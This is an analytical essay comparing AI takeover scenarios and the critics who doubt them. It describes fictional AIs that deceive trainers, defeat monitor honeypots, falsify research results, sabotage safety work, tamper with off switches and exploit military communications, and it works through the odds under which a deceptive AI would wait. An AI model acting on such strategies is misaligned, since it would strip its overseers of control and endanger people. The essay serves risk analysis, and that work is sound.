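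By December, members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military leaders are consulting Agent-5 for hours every day. It wins them over with good advice and exchanges of favours, not hypnotic speeches. Kokotajlo and colleagues claim that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. If so, an AI well short of superintelligence could manage this part of a takeover, provided officials already wanted to believe the AI.

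The AIs gain physical power later, and this requires more capable systems. In 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing about the United States. Both countries open special economic zones, where AI plans the factories and directs the human workers who build them. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1. People believe it will serve both countries, but it serves the AIs. It continues to expand with human permission. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons, and drones kill most of the survivors.

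In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, people might last have stopped the killing in December 2027, two and a half years before it happens. An open coup would already be possible then, but Agent-5 holds back because people could probably still switch it off and have the advantage in physical force, including nuclear weapons. Agent-5 values reliability over speed because it would lose very little by waiting a few years and could lose everything if an attempt failed.

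Life improves for most people between the two dates, with new medicines, generous payments for those who lose their jobs and less partisan politics. People ridicule those who had predicted disaster. By 2029 everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, but with each uneventful week people become more confident that it won't happen.

### U3

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a story by AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, is set in 2025 and 2026. In it, humans lose control of an AI called U3 months, rather than years, before it attacks. Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare and says he does not expect progress to be this fast.

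In this scenario, U3 writes almost all the code at a company called OpenEye by October 2025, while people still choose the research directions. Two months later, U3 starts most experiments itself, and staff look at about 1% of them. OpenEye measures how quickly U3 completes difficult research tasks compared with human experts. At first U3 is ten times as fast, which gives the company the equivalent of a thousand copies of its best researcher. It then reaches twenty times the experts' speed and, within weeks, a hundred times.

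U3 reasons in strings of numbers that people cannot read, and its goals drift away from what OpenEye intended. For a while the company keeps it in check by staging fake rebellions to test whether the copies of U3 that act as monitors will report the others. This stops working in March 2026, when a copy can show other copies that a situation is real, for instance by mentioning something about the internet that no human tester would have thought of. U3 then secretly takes control of OpenEye's data centres and decides what the researchers see, including the results of their experiments on detecting lies. It estimates that they would need nearly six months to remove it, a delay that no company with rivals four months behind would accept.

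If anyone discovers the intrusion, U3 plans to blame an outside hacker and offer to help clean up. Meanwhile it lets a spy steal a copy of it, and soon it is running in Israel, China and Russia, and on rented machines around the world. Clymer writes that at this stage "humanity has already lost", although almost nobody in the story knows there is a conflict.

But U3 has hardly any physical power. Several months later, people still outnumber robots by a million to one. The AI in *AI 2027* waits for people to build robots, but U3 thinks it has no time to wait. Other companies' AIs are becoming stronger and more numerous, and one of them, Claudius, is already telling people that U3 is misaligned. Around the middle of 2026, U3 therefore uses forged messages to provoke a war between the United States and China, and then releases engineered diseases. (Clymer's dates are slightly inconsistent, because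 the diseases come after the start of the war but are dated June, while the war is dated July.) By January 2027, only 3% of people are alive.

The attack goes less smoothly than the seizure of OpenEye. The nuclear war U3 hopes for doesn't happen. Some governments refuse to surrender and bomb its bases, and it survives partly because many of the bases are decoys. Clymer says he struggled with this half of the story. He had not studied biology seriously since school, and he expected expert readers to find holes. The outcome already seemed clear to him once U3 controlled a meaningful share of the world's AI chips. But he found it unsatisfying to let superintelligence alone explain the ending, and he kept writing because part of him wanted to see how it could happen. The later chapters illustrate one way such an AI might win, but provide little evidence that it would.

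### Cotra's argument from training

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report supplied the numbers for Karnofsky's population of AIs. Her 2022 essay is about why AIs inside a company would want to take over. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines that a company called Magma trains a single model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks and rewards it according to human judgements and other measures of success. She argues that a takeover is then more likely than not, given three assumptions:

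- Magma and its competitors keep building stronger models, and do not pause before the models could defeat humanity;
- this kind of training is enough to produce an AI that can advance science by itself;
- Magma works hard on everyday safety but takes only basic precautions against a takeover.

Cotra finds the second assumption plausible and adopts the other two to see what would follow. She also says the exact story is very unlikely and that she expects development to be slower and more gradual.

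Alex first learns in a laboratory, where it has no internet connection and people can easily shut it down. The people who reward it sometimes believe false things, overlook slow-moving harms or prefer flattery, so a model that exploits these weaknesses gets more reward than one that is always honest. Alex understands its training well enough to see this, and it learns to appear honest and safe whenever somebody might check, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". Better tests do not necessarily help, because they may teach Alex to recognise tests. Magma will see the same good behaviour whether or not Alex is honest.

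Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to do research. They design better chips, earn money for more computers and improve their own software, so they become both more numerous and more capable. Cotra compares Magma's staff to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of the next three centuries. The staff can no longer judge individual decisions, so they reward Alex for rough signs of success, such as rising profits. Alex could now get more reward by taking control of the rewards than by pleasing anyone. If it has developed some other goal, it could still pursue that goal more freely without human supervisors.

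To see why Alex would wait, suppose it receives 90% of the maximum reward for cooperating, all of it for seizing control, and nothing for a failed attempt. Trying then raises its expected reward only if the chance of success is above 90%. If Magma also punishes failure with a penalty as large as the maximum reward, the threshold rises to 95%. Cotra makes the same point without numbers, arguing that Magma may teach Alex to be more patient by punishing the failed attempts it catches.

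The main dispute is about what training produces. Some people told Cotra that honesty or obedience might be an especially simple strategy, which training would tend to find even if deception were rewarded slightly more. She replies that it is risky to count on training to be powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist but too weak to discover that deception is rewarded more. Others compared AIs to humans, most of whom have ambitions but will not kill for them. She replies that people under the total control of a group with different values might well rebel without being psychopaths. These replies don't settle the dispute, and Cotra notes that both sides can explain the same experiments, because a model that is really safe and one that is waiting for a chance to rebel would pass the same tests.

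In the essay, Cotra assumes, without offering evidence, that Alex's copies could collectively defeat humanity. Her argument is about motive and how human oversight weakens once research moves faster than people can follow.

### The level at which control is lost

On a simple reading of these stories, moderately superhuman AIs gain control while people still do part of the work, and a superintelligence later carries out the open takeover. The second part fits all three stories. In *AI 2027*, the AI that does the killing is Consensus-1, which is far more capable than any human. U3 reaches about a thousand times the speed of human experts before it attacks, and Cotra's Alex attacks when it expects to win against everyone.

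The part about control fits less well, because people could still have won when Agent-4 was designing its successor. Agent-4 is clearly in the middle range at that point. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "somewhat superhuman" and rate it as able to replace a team of 200 top experts for a month. In the alternative, slowdown ending, only two of the Oversight Committee's ten members vote differently, which reverses its 6–4 decision. OpenBrain then locks the memory bank through which Agent-4's copies exchange thoughts, so they have to write to each other in English. The safety team uses weaker models to search those messages for lies. Agent-4 does not fight back and mostly keeps to its assigned tasks, and people remain in control.

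The decisive step in the race ending therefore comes after the vote, once Agent-5 has won over the committee and the officials. In the story, superintelligence already exists by December 2027, the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control. Agent-4 prepares the takeover while only moderately superhuman, but the much stronger Agent-5 makes it irreversible. Martin and Clarke's test, which changes one human decision at a time, also counts against this scenario, because the outcome depends so heavily on two votes. In the scenario's defence, the pressure from DeepCent would remain after a different vote, and a less cautious company might never have set up a committee.

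U3 is harder to place. It works a hundred times faster than experts when it takes over OpenEye's data centres, but speed does not show how much better its ideas are. A human-level researcher sped up enough and a real superintelligence could both work that fast. Clymer describes U3 as an expert whose explanations convey only a small part of what it knows, and he later uses the word "superintelligence", so it is probably past the middle range when people lose control. People lose control of Alex gradually. It starts out able to do whatever a human scientist can do at a computer, only faster, and Cotra doesn't say how far it has advanced by the time people can no longer stop it.

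The reading is therefore about half right. The AIs begin to gain control at the middle level, but they are at or above the top of that level by the time people can no longer take control back. None of the three stories has a moderately superhuman AI defeat a prepared opponent, so they are weak evidence that one could. They better support the narrower claim that such an AI might secretly help create something stronger that could.

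In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenblatt mentions an exception that he calls the "sudden robot coup". The United States and China each build a huge army of autonomous robots to compete with the other, and the robots then seize power. He thinks this does not require very superhuman abilities. The AIs win because people have already given them control of the armies, an advantage that an AI controlling little more than one company does not have.

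Speed also matters to the narrower claim. In *AI 2027*, four months pass between the first AI that surpasses human researchers and superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues say progress could plausibly be five times slower, which would turn four months into twenty. Agent-4 would then have to hide its intentions for well over a year from people who, in the scenario, became suspicious within weeks.

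The stories also assume that their AIs (Agent-3, Agent-4 and U3) reason in a form that people cannot read. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that if the first AIs to automate research still thought in mostly truthful English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and their story would be more hopeful. As far as they knew when they wrote, no leading company had adopted unreadable reasoning in its best models, but they forecast that doing so would become worthwhile by April 2027. Researchers can check whether companies adopt it as new models appear, which is not true of most things in these scenarios.

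### What each story assumes

| Question | *AI 2027*, race ending | Clymer's U3 | Cotra's Alex |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable are the AIs at the decisive step? | Agent-4, somewhat above the best experts, prepares it; Agent-5, reaching superintelligence, completes it | 100 times the speed of experts, and probably beyond the middle range | Begins as a fast expert scientist; level when control is lost not stated |
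| How capable are they in the open takeover? | Superintelligent | About 1,000 times the speed of experts | Able to defeat all of humanity, by assumption |
| How many copies run, and how fast? | 300,000 of Agent-4 at 50 to 60 times human speed, then 400,000 of Agent-5 | At first the equivalent of 1,000 top researchers; later number not given | Hundreds of thousands or millions, many times faster than people |
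| What access did people grant, and what did the AIs seize? | Granted: research, cybersecurity, then government, military and factories. Seized: influence over Agent-5's goals | Granted: research and security work. Seized: data centres, foreign footholds and weapons | Granted: internet access and research across many fields. Seized: eventually, its rewards and everything that protects them |
| Which AIs act together? | Copies of Agent-4, then Agent-5, and from 2028 the leading Chinese AI | Copies of U3, including those meant to monitor it | Copies of a single model |
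| What do they still need people for? | Approval at first, then building factories until robots can do it | Laboratory work, then labour in its bases | Computers and rewards at first, and probably building what it designs |

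## Takeover by AIs already running much of the economy and the military

The AIs in *AI 2027* and Clymer's story start inside one company and have to become much stronger before they can defeat everyone else. If people had instead spent years handing over work, so that AIs managed the power grid, flew the drones, audited the accounts and wrote most of the code, the AIs might take control just by no longer doing what people tell them. On this view, the AIs may not have to be much more capable than the workers they replaced, because delegation would already have given them most of what a takeover needs.

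### When automated systems fail together

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described this kind of takeover in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought the usual picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong. His alternative has two parts.

In the first part, society gets very good at improving whatever it can measure. An AI can learn to reduce reported crime by trying a huge number of strategies and keeping the ones that work, but it can't learn to prevent crime this way because nobody can quickly tell whether it has succeeded. As AIs make more of the decisions, police forces keep complaints down by hiding their failures, and companies raise profits by manipulating customers. For a while people notice these problems and correct them. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for people to work out, so they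 delegate those as well, and they gradually lose their influence over the future without any attack.

The second part adds AIs that want influence for themselves. Like Cotra's Alex, they behave well in training, in this case because high scores get them deployed. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such AIs. He warns that giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice could make matters worse, because seeming nice would then be the best way to gain influence. People can't rely on their own judgement to catch AIs that outthink them, so they need automated monitors, which may also want influence.

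At first, the influence-seeking AIs do useful work and give sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might steal its customers' money, or a police system might seize resources to keep people from shutting it down. Most people understand the danger in general terms, but safety measures are expensive, and governments may not act until they get a clear warning shot, a visible failure that alerts people before they lose control. If people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning.

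The decisive step comes when people can no longer recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail at about the same time. Until then, an AI that misbehaves can expect to lose its position, but afterward it may gain more by seizing what it can during a catastrophe. Christiano expects the catastrophe to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems react badly to the shock and make it worse, which puts other systems in situations unlike anything in their training. Frightened people make mistakes too. Ordinary disasters can also spread this way, but this one would leave people sharing the world with powerful AIs that they couldn't remove.

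Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out. They panic and try to respond, but their response also fails because it depends on the same automated institutions.

In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that the post left readers thinking no robot armies were involved, citing a Vox article as an example. He thought it important to explain that the AIs end up controlling military force. Christiano agreed that control of the military was central to what he meant by influence. But he expected people to lose control before a robot army could beat a united humanity, because "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war". He also expected AI to become this dangerous only shortly before a period of extremely rapid technological change, so the AIs in his scenario might be close to human level for perhaps only about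 a year.

### Two stories from 2021

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a failure of outer alignment, in which the goal people train AIs to pursue differs from what they want. In the story, people train AIs to produce results that look good to human judges. The AIs do this, so the failure doesn't depend on them having secret ambitions.

The AIs first run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. They then start to design drones, choose investments and advise the American military on what to buy. People can no longer follow the details, so they judge the AIs by results. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city and then corrupt the city's communications so that everything appears fine. People respond by adding satellites and other independent checks, and by penalising any result that later turns out to be false. These fixes work for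 years. People could still shut the system down, but any country that did so alone would fall hopelessly behind its military rivals.

This story ends in a deliberate attack. The AIs break into the sensors that people rely on, seize data centres and replace the data used to judge them with data that always looks good. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. But by then AIs have designed most of the machinery and no human expert understands it, so the AIs are no longer near human level. Weaker AIs helped make people dependent on AI, but they did not carry out the attack. Christiano says the story is more pessimistic than what he actually expects. He thinks people would probably have more time to solve the problem and make more progress on it.

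Andrew Critch's "Production Web" scenario, from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), describes a takeover without an attack. It begins with software that helps managers run their companies. The software soon does most of the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities start to trade with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a network that needs nothing from companies outside it. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves government auditors with hardly any records to examine.

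The companies sell people excellent goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to show in court that they are doing any harm. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, their facilities are everywhere and well defended, and they supply people's basic needs. The companies keep producing until they have used up or destroyed the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need, and people die as a side effect.

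Critch tells the story three times with different details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves and regulators demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules. Some people ask their governments to shut the network down, but the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The outcome is always the same because competition drives it. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one member, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Closing or fixing one company would likewise not stop the others.

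The Production Web assumes less capability in each AI than most takeover stories do. Each system has to manage a company or write software about as well as people do, only faster and more cheaply. But competition alone can't explain the ending, because an automated company that served its shareholders' interests could compete just as hard without using up their oxygen. The companies must also have the wrong goals. Critch says that training gave them opaque goals that only roughly amount to "maximizing production". He doesn't explain how the factories came to be so well defended, or what happened to the armies that might have stopped them. If people still commanded those armies, the companies would need much more than good management software to overcome them.

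### Millions of near-human assistants

Production Web has no clear timetable, but Tom Davidson's Compute-Centric Framework, a model of how quickly AI might advance, suggests that a similar transfer of power could take only a few years. In 2023 Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published several stories based on the model on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, after speaking to people involved with Davidson's report, including Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI.

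Davidson forecasts fast but continuous progress, with no single AI suddenly jumping far ahead of the rest. In this scenario, people hand over large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants with close to human-level abilities. In Alexander's account, the main transition lasts three or four years, after which AIs are so much more capable than people that human choices no longer matter much.

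The stories begin when somebody develops an AI as intelligent as the smartest people. Within months, millions of workers have an assistant that capable, and research of every kind speeds up. Factories and physical experiments are now the slowest part, so companies automate those too. The outcome then depends on the AIs' goals. In the best case, they share people's goals and find a way to protect the world from the weapons that more advanced AIs could design. In a worse case, their goals are slightly wrong and they come to control most of the economy, but they keep a legal system that also protects people. Alexander compares people in that world to Native Americans in the modern United States, who lost a conflict and have little power but still have legal rights. Kokotajlo gave something like this only about a 5% chance of working.

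Alexander also uses the European conquest of the Americas to explain why people might give up power despite seeing the danger. A leader losing a civil war would offer the British a foothold in return for military help, and the leader's enemies would then have to make a similar deal with the French. After enough of these deals, Europeans controlled the whole country. The United States might likewise use AIs in a few important areas to get ahead of China, and China would do the same. Each government would treat misalignment as a problem to solve later.

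For a while, people could do enough damage to deter the AIs from fighting them. This protection would fade as AIs became smarter and more numerous and took over more of the economy, and probably the armed forces. People's rights might then depend on whether any faction of AIs wanted them as allies. The slower transition would give people some chances to correct mistakes. Alexander suggests that governments could use the time to offer rewards to misaligned AIs that confess.

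The comparison shows how divided defenders can gradually let a newcomer in. It helps less in judging whether near-human AIs could complete a takeover, because the Europeans won over centuries, while Davidson's AIs would have only a few years at roughly human level. Alexander's AIs can wait until they are far more capable than people, so his stories don't show that they could win before then.

### Robot armies and patient AIs

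In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenblatt describes two routes in which people build much of what the AIs need. One is a "sudden robot coup" by rival American and Chinese robot armies. The AIs already control the weapons and can coordinate extremely closely, so they don't need to be very superhuman. They might also use cyberattacks to disrupt the human response, so they could strike while people still believed the human army was stronger. Once they had won, they might not need to kill anyone, because resistance would be pointless.

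An army would presumably fit its robots with off switches, but Greenblatt thinks it would be hard to make them reliable. The switch must respond to a remote signal, and clever AIs must not be able to tamper with it or block the signal. These requirements are in tension. People could instead keep control of the ammunition or fuel, but this would slow the army down, and a government that feared a faster enemy might decide against it.

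In the other route, "humans give the AIs everything they need", the AIs sabotage any research that might expose them but otherwise behave very well. They help cure diseases and build up industry, and most people conclude that the arrival of AI has been a success. The AIs come to run all the armies and a vast industrial economy, and they use force only if people then become an obstacle. They might never need to use it. People could live happily on Earth while the AIs settled space for their own purposes, though this would still be a takeover.

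The AIs need hardly any skill at fighting on this route, but they have to keep up a deception for years, perhaps across several generations of models, while researchers look for evidence of it. The robot coup requires a much shorter deception, but it works only if governments have already automated their armed forces.

### How much delegation would be enough

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) imagines the work AIs do before anything goes wrong. They design and run factories, warehouses and data centres. They write most code, make most trades, run most investment firms and handle complicated lawsuits. They also do most of the monitoring of other AIs, and would do the fighting in a war. Christiano thinks that if all of these AIs wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed.

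He doesn't consider this the controversial part of his argument, because he expects AIs to have the same collective power in futures that go well. In those futures, people wait to give AIs that power until they are confident the AIs won't use it to take over. He also thought in February 2023 that people would probably survive if every existing system based on deep learning, the method behind modern AI, turned against them at once. The threshold for a takeover therefore lies somewhere in the very wide range between the AI of early 2023 and the world described in his list.

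The threshold also depends on what each AI expects the others to do. Christiano compares the situation to a revolt or a coup, which can have two stable outcomes. An AI that expects the rest to obey will obey too, because they would help people stop it, but if it expects them to rebel, it has much less to fear from joining them. A war could push the AIs from obeying to rebelling, because people would find it harder to notice and correct problems.

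Suppose there are 100 equally powerful AI systems and a takeover needs 60 of them. If ten start to misbehave during a war, the other 90 have little reason to join in. But if a takeover needs only 15, those ten are already two-thirds of the number required, and any system that has been waiting for an opportunity may decide to join them. Each further handover of power to AIs lowers the number needed, so delegation can make the situation less stable even while every AI is still behaving well.

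The risk also depends on how people divide the work among the AIs. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that the most influential AIs would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so would have reason to police one another. He pointed out that the world might not recover if every national leader launched a coup on the same day, but that doesn't make such coups likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that many military commanders seized power during China's warlord era without any strong agreement between them. Ngo thought that joint action would be difficult if each AI had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. If he is right, a few AIs that each run a whole army or power network are more dangerous than thousands that share the same work.

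### A large share of the work or a few critical functions

Suppose AIs do 70% of office work in one country, but people still command the armed forces and run the power stations and telephone networks. If the AIs stopped obeying, the economy would collapse, but the government could send soldiers to cut off the data centres. In a second country, AIs do only 10% of the work, but this includes air defence, military supply, communications and control of the power grid. Most people there would hardly notice that AI had changed anything, but in a crisis the government might be unable to contact or move its troops.

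A country is probably closer to a takeover if AIs run its critical functions than if they run only functions it can do without. A function is critical if people could neither go without it nor do it themselves for as long as it would take to remove the AIs. A country can go a year without automated advertising, but not nearly that long without electricity, so AI control of the grid is dangerous unless human operators can restore the supply quickly.

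Control of critical functions would help AIs win a conflict, but doing a large share of the work would also protect them before one, because people would be reluctant to switch them off while that was still possible. The governments in Critch's third version face this problem when they consider a shutdown. Christiano made a similar point in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once AIs are collectively much more powerful than people, nobody can reverse the change, because almost everyone who does anything in the world opposes reversing it, and by then most of that "everyone" is AI.

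### What military coups suggest

Military coups show how a small group can take over a state by controlling a few important positions. In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half of all coup attempts fail. Singh argues that a coup is mainly a coordination game, in which each officer tries to join the side the others will join. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, officers on the ground can't easily tell whether a coup is succeeding, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

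So the plotters need enough force to convince everyone else that they have already won, whatever share of the army that takes. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), a review of Singh's book, describes how such perceptions worked against the plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup. They had much more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. The plotters called off their attack on parliament because they doubted that their own troops would obey.

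By this reasoning, communications might be the most valuable function for AIs to control. AIs that ran a military network could tell each unit that the others had surrendered, or forge an order to stay in barracks. They might then win while controlling only a minority of the weapons, since most of the remaining forces would do nothing.

Orbach thinks Singh's theory is broadly right but doubts some of his conclusions. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and his data leave out every coup before 1950. In Japan in 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied large parts of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers began to think the rebels would win. The coup failed after the emperor, whom even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put it down. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station, as Singh would have advised, but President Erdoğan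 spoke to the nation through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks and the coup failed. AIs would therefore need to control far more than one network, and people might still rally behind a leader they trusted.

An AI takeover would differ from a human coup in several ways, some of which would help the AIs. Coup plotters depend on soldiers who can desert, as the Japanese rebels' troops eventually did, whereas an AI that controls drones directly needs only the loyalty of other AIs. It can also copy a commander's voice or signature, so people might obey it without knowing a coup was under way.

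Other differences from a coup would make an AI takeover harder. Orbach notes that both sides in a coup want to rule the country without ruining it, so the losers often surrender or flee. An undecided officer can hope to keep his job under the new government. People who believed that AIs were about to disempower everyone would have much less reason to join the winning side, unless the AIs offered them a deal or hid behind a human leader. A new military government can also expect most people to go to work the next morning, while AIs that had taken over might not be able to.

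A coup also has to succeed in only one country, and another coup can reverse it, whereas an AI takeover has to last and has to defeat or outlast every government that could resist. In his discussion with Christiano, Shulman imagined AIs taking over the United States and China while humans kept control of Japan's robot army, with AI-controlled and human-controlled states both surviving afterwards. The history of coups therefore supports the idea that a minority in the right positions can paralyse a government, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AIs could turn that success into permanent control of the world.

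### What the scenarios assume

Production Web and the robot coup are the only scenarios here that could plausibly reach the decisive step with AIs near human level. In the others, the AIs probably become much more capable before the end, or their capability level is unclear.

| Scenario | How capable are the AIs at the decisive step? | How many copies run, and how fast? | What did people grant, and what did the AIs seize? | Which AIs act together? | What do they still need people for? |
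|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Better than people at reaching measurable targets; no clear decisive step | Millions of systems | Granted: growing influence over business, policing and law. Seized: nothing openly | None need to; each pursues its own target | Not stated |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Able to outthink human monitors; exact level not stated | Not stated | Granted: work across the economy, police and army. Seized: control during a crisis | Many systems that fail together, perhaps without a plan | Not stated |
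| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Beyond human understanding by the time of the attack | Not stated; much faster than people | Granted: factories, finance and defence. Seized: sensors and data centres | Most systems, with or without an agreement | Very little by the end |
| Production Web | About as good as human managers and engineers, but faster | Systems in nearly every industry | Granted: whole companies. Seized: resources that people need to live | Companies that trade with one another | Nothing, once robots replace the workers |
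| Alexander's stories | Near human level at first, far above it later | Millions | Granted: most of the economy and probably the armed forces. Seized: whatever people still hold | Factions, perhaps one for each developer's model | Physical work at first |
| Sudden robot coup | Not very superhuman | Vast robot armies | Granted: weapons and military control. Seized: off switches and the government | The AIs in one or both armies | Not stated |
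| Humans give the AIs everything they need | Able to deceive researchers for years; far stronger later | Not stated | Granted: industry, armies and perhaps spacecraft. Seized: influence over safety research | AIs that keep the same secret | Building up industry and the armies at first |

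## Why critics think partial delegation would not be enough

Production Web and the sudden robot coup both depend on people having handed whole industries or armies over to AI. Some critics doubt that people would give that much control to AIs near human level. Others think an attack would fail even if people did, because those under attack would also have capable AI.

### Capability is not power

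In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the world as electricity did, but that the change will take decades. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically very similar to their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly try to make powerful AIs safe, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable AIs from becoming powerful.

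These critics expect people to grant AI access slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. They had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to test. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a medical software company, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned to base its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because trials on real roads had to be safe, while the program AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

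On this view, an AI would have to succeed at many minor jobs before anyone trusted it with a power grid. Its operators could then give it only the access its task requires, audit its work, make its actions reversible and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon approve everything without checking, or the company would lose to a less careful competitor. They think the market usually rewards good control. Among self-driving companies, the cautious Waymo leads, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that the market did not reward good control in social media, partly because it is hard to prove that a feed caused any particular harm. A hidden takeover attempt would pose the same problem, since nothing would visibly go wrong until late.

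Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Experiments in which an AI talks people into giving a small bonus to charity don't test the prediction about persuasion, because people often give to charity willingly. If that prediction is right, an escaped AI would find it hard to recruit helpers for a plan that would harm them. But the officials who come to rely on Agent-5 in *AI 2027* believe that relying on it is in their interest.

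The two have since published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which compares their view with *AI 2027*, and are turning the essay into a book. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) restated the argument in four stages: better models, useful products, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around the technology. He claims the last stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software engineering. Factory owners gained little when they replaced steam engines with electric motors, and they needed about forty years to redesign their factories around electric power.

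Narayanan's team also measured the reliability of AI agents. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, and a company could then safely use it for those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, which would make it almost useless for work that nobody checks. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose steeply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

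Poor reliability would also make a secret plot difficult. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and the AI must get every one right to avoid discovery. If it succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete the plan about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure rises to about 60%. These figures are pessimistic, because some mistakes would be harmless and people might take others for ordinary bugs. But an AI that is excellent at most tasks can still be too unreliable to carry out a long plan in secret.

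### Adoption inside AI companies

The evidence from hospitals and roads has little bearing on AI companies, where the takeover in *AI 2027* begins. Greenblatt argues that these companies have unusually strong reasons to automate their own work first. They can test new code on their own computers within hours, without the kinds of trials or licences required in medicine and driving. Narayanan told an audience of AI researchers that they and software engineers had faced the question of how to adapt before lawyers or journalists did.

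*Lab vs. Life*, an essay that compares *AI as Normal Technology* with *AI 2027*, adds two replies on behalf of people who expect fast progress. An AI that became extremely good at programming in a laboratory might develop general skills that helped it learn other work quickly. And a few companies might ignore the usual caution, as Uber ignored taxi laws, and drive their slower competitors out of business.

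Narayanan answers that automating AI research would not by itself give AI power elsewhere. He expects AI to improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making a model run more efficiently. It would still struggle with creative work, which is much harder to score. Even a superb medical AI would have to wait for clinical trials. In the keynote, however, he says that his framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, breaks the pattern. In earlier remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, he had said that even recursive self-improvement would probably follow the pattern.

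The disagreement therefore depends on whether progress inside an AI company can continue without years of feedback from the outside world. If it can, Agent-4 needs only one employer with lax rules to begin helping a much stronger successor. Otherwise, the AIs stay near human level while everyone else learns to manage them. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the "biggest blank spots" in his model. He thinks the process could stall for lack of computing power or accelerate enormously.

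Gradual trust also protects people better from incompetent AIs than from patient ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to get paperclips as quickly as possible and steals them. Its owners would shut it down long before they let it run anything important. Cotra's Alex would pay for the paperclips, because it behaves well whenever someone might be watching. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's inner workings and use other AIs to help find signs of it. These methods may work, but the need for them means that a good record is not enough to show that an AI is safe to trust.

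They also exclude military AI from their analysis, because much of it is classified and it has unusual dynamics. Their argument therefore applies much more to Production Web, where ordinary companies hand over control, than to the robot coup. It is also partly a recommendation. *Lab vs. Life* reduces it to a prediction that no fast path leads to AI so general and intelligent that it departs from the pattern of past technologies, and a choice by people to keep themselves in charge. Narayanan considers a future in which AIs own and run companies already dystopian, even if the AIs are aligned, and expects that preventing it will take a hard political fight.

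### Buterin's defenders

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a different objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), published on his own website. He expects slower progress than in *AI 2027*, but sets that dispute aside. In the scenario, he says, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put filters and sensors in people's buildings.

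He begins with the disease that kills most people in the race ending. Better ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light might cut transmission fourfold. Sensors that tell people at once that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by another factor of 1.5. Together these give:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

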